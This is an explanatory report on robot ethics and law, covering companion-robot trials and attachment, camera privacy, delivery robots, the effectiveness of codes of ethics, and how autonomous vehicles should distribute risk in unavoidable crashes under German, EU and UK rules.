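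Dependence on a robot is a problem even when the robot works well. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would soon stop working because they relied on its servers. Parents had to explain this to children who had treated Moxie as a friend. The company later offered a way to run the robot without those servers. A legal duty to plan for such closures would be a small burden compared with the distress it could prevent.

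### What trials of companion robots have found

PARO is a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes or speaks to it. In the largest trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to PARO, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care, so that residents would not see another group's treatment. Those with a seal spent 15 minutes alone with it three times a week for ten weeks.

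Video recordings showed that PARO increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire found no difference between the groups. PARO held residents' attention better than the plush toy did and led them to talk more, but it was not clearly better at improving their mood or reducing their agitation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold, which a plush toy provides for a small fraction of PARO's price of several thousand dollars.

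Later trials are more encouraging but much smaller. Pu and colleagues (2020) studied 43 residents with dementia and chronic pain. Observers recorded less pain in those given PARO than in those receiving usual care, and the PARO group needed less extra medication. In the CARESSES trial, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, with 33 care home residents for two weeks and reported better emotional well-being. Neither trial compared the robot with a plush toy, so neither shows how much the robotics added.

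Some of the boldest claims come from programmes with no comparison group. New York State reported a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among older people who received ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. People who agree to use the robot may differ from those who refuse it, and they may also feel less lonely because officials began checking on them.

### The few rules on attachment and human care

Some binding rules are relevant to these questions. The AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Neither rule clearly covers an owner who grows too fond of a robot seal that is never presented as alive. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers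 to consider psychological stress from working with a machine, but that is a different problem from attachment.

New York and California have passed laws on AI companions, written mainly for chatbots. They require operators to disclose that the companion is artificial and to have a plan for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. The laws could also apply to some talking robots, but disclosure does not help a family judge how much time with a robot is too much. The EU's new product liability rules cover medically recognised psychological harm, so compensation may be available in extreme cases, though not for ordinary loneliness.

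In a non-binding resolution in 2017, the European Parliament warned that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care. Australian law requires care homes to provide an average of 215 minutes of care per resident per day, including 44 from a registered nurse, and time with a robot does not count. Australia introduced the rule because of understaffing, not robots, and it does not guarantee conversation or affection. But because inspectors can check compliance, it does more to stop robots replacing residents' carers than most guidelines on robot ethics do.

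### Who sees through the robot's cameras?

Home robots need cameras to find their way, and people may be watching the footage. In 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. When NEO cannot do a task by itself, a remote worker can operate it and see through its cameras. 1X says that owners must approve these sessions and can block off rooms or blur people. These safeguards help the owner, but a visiting child or a cleaner has not agreed to be watched.

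Promises about access can also fail once a manufacturer passes data to others. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that images from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached private social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the images to a contractor whose workers labelled them to train iRobot's software. iRobot said the people recorded had agreed to take part in testing, but some of them told the magazine they felt misled. In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse through their speakers. A robot that processes images on board and deletes them would avoid most of these risks, though its makers would have less data to improve it with.

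Robots on the street record people who never chose to use them. Police in San Francisco and Arizona have obtained robotaxi footage with search warrants, and in 2025 Los Angeles police published Waymo video of a hit-and-run. Such footage can help catch dangerous drivers, and Waymo says it requires a valid legal request and challenges requests that are too broad. But its newest cars have 13 cameras each, so a fleet of 3,000 would carry about 39,000. A request for footage of everyone who passed a clinic or a protest would intrude on many more people than a warrant for one crash, and a company's policy protects them less than a law forbidding such requests would.

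### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots raise similar questions about people who don't benefit from them. Serve Robotics, which operates them in Los Angeles, gave police video that helped convict two people who had tried to steal one. The robots also take up space on the pavement, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that the pedestrians who must share it with them include children on their own, people with pushchairs and people with limited mobility.

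Several American states give delivery robots the legal status of pedestrians, at least for some purposes. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows them to weigh up to 550 pounds without their load and travel at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. An unloaded robot at those limits has about 50 times the kinetic energy of an 80-kilogram person walking at 3 miles per hour. The classification conveniently lets the robots use pavements and crossings, but it poorly reflects the danger they pose.

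It also does not settle who should give way. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, reported that a Starship delivery robot had blocked the ramp she needed to get off a busy road. Starship suspended its service there while it investigated. A person in the robot's place could have seen her difficulty and stepped aside. In response to such concerns, Toronto banned the robots from its pavements in 2021, while San Francisco limited their number and required permits. A ban seems excessive for a light robot that moves at walking pace on a wide pavement, but a company that wants to use a public path for profit should first have to show that its robots reliably make way for wheelchairs.

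## Do codes of ethics change how autonomous machines are built?

Few laws deal with people's attachment to robots, but several codes of ethics do. Governments, research funders and engineering bodies have been writing such codes for about twenty years. There is little evidence that reading a code changes what an engineer does. Codes seem to have more effect when somebody checks compliance, or when a law, a contract or a court gives them force.

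### Asimov's laws

The most famous rules for robots come from fiction. In the 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws. A robot must not injure people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

Asimov often wrote about how his laws of robotics go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because the robot was expensive, its makers gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where this drive balances its drive to obey the order.

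The laws fail as a specification for more basic reasons. An engineer cannot program a ban on "harm" without deciding what counts as harm and how likely it has to be. Every robotaxi trip carries a small risk of injuring someone, so a car that strictly obeyed the first law would never move. Under the second law, a delivery robot would have to hand its parcel to any stranger who asked. The laws also place the duties on the robot, which cannot be held accountable for breaking them.

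### Codes for the people who build robots

In 2010 a group of experts convened by British research funders, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, replaced Asimov's laws with five principles for people:

- Nobody should design robots mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans, not robots, are responsible, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
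- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

These principles give the duties to people who can carry them out, but they have no legal force.

South Korea tried to give a code of ethics a legal basis. Its government announced a robot ethics charter in 2007, and the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) provides that the government "may" adopt one but does not require it to. The Act's main purpose is to develop the robot industry. In 2011 the security scholar Ju Il-yeop was still calling for the charter to be enacted.

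In August 2026 South Korea adopted seven ethical principles for AI in general. An editorial in 전자신문, *AI윤리, 정의로운 활용 첫걸음이다* (2026), welcomes them as norms for self-regulation. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개* (김, 2026) reports that when the government published the draft, civil society groups asked for a way to obtain redress and companies asked for concrete guidance.

Standards bodies have tried to turn principles into engineering work. BS 8611, a British standard published in 2016 and revised in 2023, applies to ethics the method engineers already use for physical hazards. Designers list "ethical hazards" such as deception, over-dependence and loss of privacy, judge how serious each one is, reduce it and check the result. But BS 8611 is a guide, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it.

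IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process in which a design team asks the people a system will affect what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can test. For a robot that helps people bathe, "dignity" might become a requirement that the camera switches off before the user undresses. The standard does not specify which values should take priority, so two companies could both follow it and build very different robots. IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, belongs to the same series.

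China published the newest code on 30 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry a prominent marker identifying them as robots, and people must be able to suspend or stop them. Xinhua's Chinese-language report describes stricter rules for robots that offer emotional interaction or long-term companionship. Developers must assess the risk that users will become attached and find it hard to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment.

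### One rule, from principle to audit

Suppose a company sells a talking companion robot to older people. Its engineers know the rule against deceiving vulnerable users, so they put a label on the robot's chest identifying it as a machine. The label may satisfy the Chinese rule on markers, but it does little to keep an owner with advanced dementia from being deceived.

The engineers must also decide how the robot responds when its owner says goodnight. It could say goodnight back, or it could ask the owner to stay and say it will miss them. The British principle does not clearly forbid the second response, since a designer could call it a harmless manner of speaking, like a line in a film.

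The company tests both versions. Owners of the second talk to it for 25 minutes a day, compared with 20 for the first, and 80 per cent of them renew their subscriptions, compared with 70 per cent. The company chooses the second version because more owners renew.

An auditor now checks the product against the Chinese guidelines. The company's records show that it optimised for renewals and never set out to increase attachment or time spent with the robot, although renewals rise with both. To catch this, the auditor would have to test the robot's behaviour, perhaps by saying goodnight to it 100 times and counting how often it pleads. The guidelines do not specify an acceptable amount of pleading.

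A company's own code can worsen the problem of owners believing that a robot cares about them. Hyodol, the Korean maker of a care robot for older people, promises encouragement, a "warm response" and "emotional stability" in its *AI Ethics Charter*. These aims are kind, but the robot's warmth may also encourage that belief.

### Evidence that codes change decisions

The best-known experiment is McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). It tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company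 had strong ethical standards. All participants then said what they would do in 11 situations.

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the situations. One situation resembled a real dispute in which an engineer took Waymo's self-driving car files home. About a tenth of the professionals said they would download the files to a personal drive, whether they had seen the code (5 of 49) or not (6 of 56).

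The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If professionals would otherwise have split evenly between two answers, the study had a good chance of detecting the code's effect only if the code changed the answers of about 27 in every 100. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, which may have made the code redundant. And the participants said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work under a deadline.

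The results were more hopeful for a situation that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cheated on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would build such software, but some of the other students said they would. Vivid cases may persuade people better than principles do, although the students who remembered the scandal may already have cared more about ethics.

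Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with robot engineers, and the other evidence is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies, mostly of business decisions, in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes interviews that Ville Vakkuri and colleagues conducted at three Finnish healthcare start-ups. Staff sometimes worried about ethical problems but had no clear way of dealing with them in their products.

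Vakkuri's group got a more encouraging result in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), which studied five student teams required to use a step-by-step method for ethical decisions in their software projects. The requirement led the students to consider ethics more, even when they had little enthusiasm for the method. Five student projects are weak evidence, but the difference from the ACM experiment makes sense because these students had to apply the method rather than just read it.

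Enforcement probably matters more than wording. In 2010, Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues combined the results of many studies of unethical choices at work. After accounting for other features of the workplace, they found that having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices.

### How a guideline gains force

A code of ethics most directly changes how autonomous machines are built when a legislature adopts it, as Germany's did in 2021 with several rules from the country's ethics commission on automated driving.

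China finalised rules in April 2026 that require organisations developing AI to set up an ethics review committee or hire one (*(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, an American research centre). Under the draft rules, reviewers would also check whether a system keeps logs that can identify who was responsible for a fault, according to Dai Yibin (2025), a philosopher at Shanghai University. The new robot guidelines give these committees something specific to apply, and *Science and Technology Daily* reports that developers should reassess a robot's risks after any major change.

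These reviews could be a strong form of enforcement, but members of a company's own committee may be reluctant to block their employer's product. The reviews also have a political purpose. CSET notes that committees must confirm that a system does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

A technical standard can also incorporate a guideline, as ISO 10218 did in 2025 with the limits on how hard a robot may hit a worker. In the EU, a machine that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If such a standard included a test for deceptive behaviour, companies would have a strong reason to pass it. China may move in this direction, since it plans at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

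Buyers can make voluntary guidelines binding by writing them into contracts. Since 2018, most technology that US federal agencies buy has had to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which began as voluntary advice on making websites usable by disabled people. South Korea could do the same with robots. 전자신문 reports that the government plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027, while a state agency drafts safety guidelines for humanoids. Requiring the purchased robots to meet those guidelines would affect manufacturers sooner than a new statute would.

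Finally, a court can treat a guideline as evidence of what a careful person would have done. Either side in a case can rely on a breach of an advisory rule in Britain's Highway Code to help prove or disprove liability, even though the breach is not itself an offence. A care home resident's lawyer could use BS 8611 in a similar way, by asking why the manufacturer never assessed a hazard that the standard describes. No court appears to have decided a robot case on this basis yet.

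Following a code would not guarantee a legal defence, because a court can find an industry's own standard too low. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about barges lost in a storm, the court held the tugboats' owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs did not carry them.

### Do codes delay regulation?

Critics call it "ethics-washing" when companies adopt a code to avoid criticism or stricter rules. *Who Speaks for Ethics* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, defines the term as "using ethical language to deflect criticism without substantive change". A government can have mixed motives too. In 2024, Shanghai published humanoid robot guidelines that companies could sign, according to 新民周刊 (2025). Under the guidelines, designers should respect human dignity, and governments, companies and universities should invest more in humanoid robots.

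The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the EU's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, complained that the drafting group had dropped its "red lines" against uses such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Five years later, the AI Act banned some forms of social scoring and made human oversight, one of the guidelines' requirements, a legal duty for high-risk systems, but it excluded military systems. The guidelines therefore did not prevent regulation, and they supplied some of its content, though there is no way to know whether legislators would have acted sooner without them.

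Defenders reply that codes cover subjects that no legislature has acted on. The British principle against deceptive robots came fourteen years before the AI Act required companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Few legislators in 2010 were thinking about companion robots, so the likely alternative to the principle was no rule, though a critic could call those fourteen years the delay they object to. The Chinese ban on optimising for attachment is also more specific than anything in EU law on care robots.

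The charge is more convincing when companies cite a voluntary code as a reason not to legislate. A government could reduce that risk by setting a date to review whether companies have followed the code and publishing what it finds.

### What roboticists think is missing

The road map by Araiza-Illan and colleagues grew out of a 2023 seminar in Germany. It lists values like those in older codes, but its list of gaps is more useful. The most urgent gaps include the lack of ways to measure whether robotics is becoming more responsible and of methods for turning values into engineering requirements. Araiza-Illan and colleagues also call for better teaching and a system for reporting irresponsible practices.

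An auditor checking the companion robot above would need several of these. The road map proposes testbeds for ethical harms, which could establish how often a robot may plead with its owner before the pleading counts as manipulation. Incident reports would help too, because if residents in three care homes became distressed when staff took a robot away, each home might otherwise think its case was unusual. Carmakers must report certain crashes to American regulators, but makers of care robots have no similar duty to report distress.

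The road map also describes an incentive in academic publishing that codes leave unchanged. Suppose one navigation system works 99 per cent of the time but never detects its own failures, while another works 90 per cent of the time but detects 99 per cent of its failures. The first gives a car undetected wrong information 1 per cent of the time, and the second 0.1 per cent. The second is much safer if the car can stop when its navigation fails, but a leading journal is more likely to publish the first.

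Only two of the road map's 31 authors list a company as their affiliation, so it is better evidence of what researchers want than of what manufacturers would accept. It also does not address legal questions. One of its longer-term ideas is cheaper insurance for robots whose makers can show that they built them responsibly, which might appeal to companies more than another list of principles would. Insurers would first need data on which design practices reduce harm, and nobody collects such data for most robots outside factories and roads.

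## Whom should a vehicle protect when it cannot avoid harm?

The code of ethics that German legislators partly wrote into law in 2021 deals with the best-known question about driverless cars. Suppose a robotaxi comes round a bend, meets a lorry on its side of the road and cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, its passenger will probably die, and if it swerves onto the pavement, it will probably kill a pedestrian. A human driver would have to react in an instant, but the engineers who write the robotaxi's software can decide months earlier, for every car in the fleet.

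### The trolley problem

Philosophers call this kind of choice a trolley problem. In the usual version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philippa Foot introduced the example in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed it in later papers.

*Tod durch Algorithmus* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019), an article on crash programming and German law, describes an earlier German version of the trolley problem. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railwayman who diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a full passenger train and kills three workers on a siding. Welzel was arguing for the acquittal of doctors who had taken part in the Nazi killing of patients and who said they had selected some victims to save many others.

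Many people would divert the tram, but hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may kill a healthy person to give their organs to five patients. The numbers are the same in both cases, so something else must matter too. One common explanation is that the surgeon uses the victim as a means of saving the others, while the person who diverts the tram does not.

### The Moral Machine

In 2016 researchers put such choices to the public through a website called the Moral Machine. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors chose the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

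The researchers varied nine factors to estimate how much each changed people's choices. These included the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in one that included most of Latin America.

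Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. They also knew exactly who would die, information no real car would have. Even a perfect survey of people's preferences would not establish what is right. Visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people, and the preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A carmaker that followed these answers would build prejudice into its cars.

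Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, although von Ungern-Sternberg takes their study to recommend that cars favour children. They advise only that a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why, because there will be a backlash when a car kills a child.

Von Ungern-Sternberg offers one explanation by comparing the right to life to the right to vote. An 18-year-old will live with an election's results for much longer than an 88-year-old, yet each has one vote, and their rights to life are equal in the same way. A defender of the public's view could reply that a child who dies loses more years, but counting years would also favor a healthy adult over a seriously ill one of the same age, which far fewer people would accept.

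### The buyers' dilemma

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked what people would want from their own car. They ran six online surveys in 2015 with a total of 1,928 American residents.

In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. People still tended to approve of the sacrifice when they imagined themselves in the car with a family member, but their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers.

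Protecting passengers creates a social dilemma because people want others to ride in cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but prefer a car that would protect them. A government could require all cars to minimise casualties, but survey participants disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 out of 100 with such a rule and 59 without it.

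Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the rule might delay safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose driverless cars would save 1,000 lives a year, and programming them to sacrifice passengers would save another 5. The programming would save 50 lives over ten years, but introducing the cars about 18 days later would cancel that benefit.

The surveys are weak evidence that such a delay would occur. Participants earned 25 cents for imagining their own deaths in a product almost none of them had used and then answering questions about it. Robotaxis also change the choice, since a passenger probably thinks more about the fare and the wait than about how the car is programmed to act in a crash.

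### Germany's ethics commission

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a Catholic bishop. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The first duty is to prevent dilemmas, for example by designing cars that drive defensively and brake well. For crashes that remain unavoidable, the commission proposed the following:

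- A car should accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- It must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

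The commission also thought that engineers could not program a choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may excuse them because of the emergency. Engineers do not face such an emergency when they program the vehicle.

The commission's members did not want to force passengers to sacrifice themselves. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge considers a case in which a child appears in front of a car on a narrow cliff road. He says programmers must not decide to send the car over the edge, so it should brake as hard as it can.

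Von Ungern-Sternberg is less protective of passengers. The law may excuse a driver who kills to survive, but a passenger in a driverless car is more like someone on a train, who makes no such decision. She concludes that the car may not give its passengers' lives priority over other people's. That seems right for a fleet operator, which can't claim to have acted on a frightened driver's instinct for survival. But it doesn't mean the car must sacrifice its passenger whenever this would save more people.

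### The hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting victims comes largely from a case about terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament authorised the armed forces to shoot down, as a last resort, an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void.

The judges held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as objects, because it would kill them "as a means to save others". This would violate their right to life and their human dignity. The judges also rejected several arguments for shooting:

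- Passengers do not consent to the risk by boarding. The judges called this idea an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- It makes no difference that the passengers may be about to die anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. Officials on the ground could rarely be sure of their fate in any case.
- The state's duty to protect people on the ground does not justify killing people in the air, to whom it owes the same duty.

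An aircraft carrying only attackers was different, because they had chosen to start the attack and could stop it. The judges struck down the whole provision anyway, because the federal parliament had no power to enact it. They did not decide whether a minister who gave the order would be guilty of a crime.

Von Ungern-Sternberg objects that letting events take their course is also a decision, with consequences for the people on the ground. The judges' answer depends on a distinction between killing people and failing to save them. Most people accept some version of this distinction, as the surgeon example suggests, but philosophers still disagree about how much it should matter when there are far more lives at stake on one side than the other.

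### Are the commission's two positions on numbers consistent?

The commission said that cars may be programmed to minimise the number of victims only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally. Its members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody knows who will be harmed. They also said that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several, even in an emergency.

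Suppose that once a year in a town of 100,000 people, a car's brakes fail in front of five people on a crossing. It can swerve, but only into one person on the pavement. If all residents are equally likely to be in any of the six places, each resident's annual risk of death is 5 in 100,000 if the car keeps going and 1 in 100,000 if it swerves. Swerving reduces everyone's risk equally, so it meets the commission's condition. But it kills someone who was in no danger in order to save five others, which the commission forbids.

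Lütge defends the commission by pointing out that the aircraft carried real people whom the authorities could identify, whereas programmers do not know who the victims will be. This is only partly convincing, because Parliament also didn't know who would be on a hijacked aircraft when it passed the law. A minister who ordered the shot would have known that particular people were on board, but a car's sensors would also have detected the person on the pavement before the car swerved.

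The vaccination comparison has a similar problem. A vaccine does not protect other people by harming the patient who has a bad reaction. Likewise, destroying the aircraft would have saved the people on the ground, and the passengers' deaths would have contributed nothing to that. The judges still regarded the passengers as a means, and on such a broad view the person on the pavement is also a means.

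The commission's positions are most consistent if the number of people matters only among those already in danger. Under this rule, a car that is about to hit two groups in the road and can avoid only one may avoid the larger, but it must not swerve into an uninvolved person on the pavement. Von Ungern-Sternberg describes a similar view as probably prevailing among German criminal lawyers. But the commission did not clearly adopt this rule. Its members wrote that a different decision "may" be necessary when several lives are already under threat, and that they had not reached agreement.

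Von Ungern-Sternberg herself would let cars count lives more generally. She argues that this respects everyone's equal right to life, because chance determines who is in the smaller group. But it is not entirely chance, since someone who usually walks or cycles alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who travels by bus. The commission's condition that everyone's risk be reduced equally would therefore rarely be met in a real town.

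### What the 2021 statute says

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act requires every driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system. In translation, following the Bundesregierung's draft, the system must:

- be designed to avoid and reduce damage
- take account of the importance of different legal interests if it cannot avoid harming one or another, with the protection of human life as the highest priority
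- provide for no further weighting by personal characteristics if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another

Under the last requirement, a manufacturer may not program a driverless car to prefer a child's life to a pensioner's. This settles a moral question in the full sense, because the requirement is binding, in force and more than a rule about who pays. The statute has no express rule about the number of people at risk. A manufacturer could argue that a duty to reduce damage supports saving the larger group, but the aircraft ruling makes that argument risky when the car would have to swerve into a bystander.

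The ban on weighting also leaves unclear whether a car may use age to predict injury. According to research that von Ungern-Sternberg cites, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old in the other car. A car that tried only to minimise deaths might therefore steer away from the older person, the opposite of what most visitors to the Moral Machine wanted. She thinks this use of age is permissible because it predicts injury rather than measuring the value of a life. But she wrote two years before the statute, and a court could read its wording as forbidding this use too.

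### What other jurisdictions provide

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also bans weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. In addition, a vehicle must not rank the lives of people outside it below those of the people inside. This second rule is clearer than anything in the German statute about passengers, and it rules out the passenger-protecting car that Bonnefon's participants wanted to buy.

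The Department for Transport's draft safety principles for Britain are more general. Under them, a car should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group and, when a risk does arise, try to minimise the potential for harm. The principles do not ban cars from distinguishing between people by personal characteristics in a crash. The department also wants cars to take extra care around vulnerable road users. This need not conflict with the German approach, since a car can slow down near a school without ranking a child's life above an adult's.

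The United States has no federal rule on the question. In 2016 the federal regulator asked manufacturers to consider how their cars would resolve ethical conflicts, but dropped the subject from its guidance the following year.

### Are such dilemmas too rare to matter?

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model for crash programming. The person at the switch decides alone and in a moment, while engineers, companies and regulators have years to decide together. The trolley problem also sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which a manufacturer cannot do. The person at the switch knows what will happen, while those programming a car must rely on probabilities. Johannes Himmelreich added in 2018 that real dilemmas are unlikely because the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to determine whom it hits. He thought philosophers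 should pay more attention to everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing.

Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even very unlikely events will happen once there are millions of driverless cars. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. At a rate of one genuine dilemma per billion miles, driverless cars would face about 3,300 a year if they did all that driving, but Waymo's fleet would probably not have faced one yet. Nobody knows the true rate. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die cannot report a dilemma, and that survivors may not have noticed one.

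Crashes in which a car must choose whom to harm are rare, which is a good reason to spend more effort on brakes than on programming that choice. But even if such crashes never happened, engineers would still face a moral question, because they have to decide how a car distributes risk in ordinary driving. A car that gives a cyclist an extra half metre moves closer to the oncoming traffic. One that drives faster past a school saves its passengers time but puts children in more danger.

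### A lorry, a cyclist and three lane positions

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) proposes a way to program such choices. The software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every person nearby. It calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would cause, on a harm scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible injury).

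Suppose a fleet of cars makes 100 million trips a year, each passing between a cyclist and a lorry. Hitting the lorry would cause the car's passenger a harm of 0.4, and hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.8. The example leaves out any harm to the lorry driver. The table gives invented numbers of collisions a year for three positions in the lane.

| Car's position | Collisions with lorry | Passengers' risk | Collisions with cyclist | Cyclists' risk | Total risk |
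|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lorry | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| In the middle | 20 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Close to the cyclist | 5 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 14 |

Geisslinger and colleagues turn three ideas of fairness into costs. If *R*<sub>P</sub> and *R*<sub>C</sub> are the risks to the passenger and the cyclist, and *H* is the harm to either person, the costs are:

- Least total risk: (*R*<sub>P</sub> + *R*<sub>C</sub>) / 2
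- Equal risk: |*R*<sub>P</sub> − *R*<sub>C</sub>|
- Protection of the worst-off: (the largest possible *H*)<sup>*γ*</sup>, where *γ* is at least 1 and reduces the influence of very unlikely harms

Each idea favours a different position. Passing close to the cyclist gives the lowest total risk, but it puts 86 per cent of that risk on someone who gains nothing when the car overtakes. The middle position makes the risks equal. Passing close to the lorry protects the worst-off, because it reduces the worst possible harm from 0.8 to 0.4.

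That last result is fragile because the formula ignores how likely a harm is. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting the cyclist from beside the lorry would raise the worst possible harm to 0.8 in all three positions, so the formula could not choose between them. Minimising the largest individual risk would be more sensible, and it favours the middle position, where neither risk is above 8.

The software multiplies each cost by a weight and adds the results. If it considered only total risk and equality of risk, the sum would be 8*w*<sub>B</sub> for the middle position and 7*w*<sub>B</sub> + 10*w*<sub>E</sub> for the position close to the cyclist, where *w*<sub>B</sub> is the weight on total risk and *w*<sub>E</sub> is the weight on equality. The car would choose the middle whenever *w*<sub>E</sub> was more than a tenth of *w*<sub>B</sub>. No ethical theory gives the right weight, so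 somebody has to choose it, and other road users have a strong interest in knowing who chose it and why.

A fourth cost accounts for responsibility. If the cyclist had broken a traffic rule, the software could, say, halve the cyclist's risk in the total. The three totals would then be 20, 12 and 8, which strengthens the case for passing close to the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people who know that driverless cars will stop from stepping in front of them. But a car may not be able to tell recklessness from a mistake, and a child who forgets to signal does not deserve to be passed more closely.

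The software also sets a maximum acceptable risk, which a car may exceed only if it has no other option. With a limit of 10 for each group, only the middle position would be acceptable. With a limit of 5, none would, and the car would have to wait behind the cyclist. If waiting added 20 seconds to each trip and created no risk of its own, it would delay passengers by a total of about 556,000 hours a year and remove a total risk of 16. That is about four years of waiting for each worst-case injury avoided. Most people would probably consider that worthwhile, and slowing down is the best answer to many such dilemmas.

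### Newer planners

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2022 software for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A car may calculate that it can safely cut in front of another vehicle when that vehicle's driver cannot anticipate the move. They tested three kinds of planner in 683 simulated scenarios. One minimised risk from the car's point of view, one minimised it from the other road users' points of view, and one balanced the two.

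Compared with the selfish planner, the balanced one increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The purely altruistic planner had the worst overall results because it put so much risk on the car. This suggests that a car can often protect others with a modest increase in risk to its passengers.

The percentages are not predictions about injuries, because they partly reflect how uncertain other people would be about the car's movements, a value the researchers set by hand. The simulated road users also never reacted to the car, whereas a real cyclist might brake or move over.

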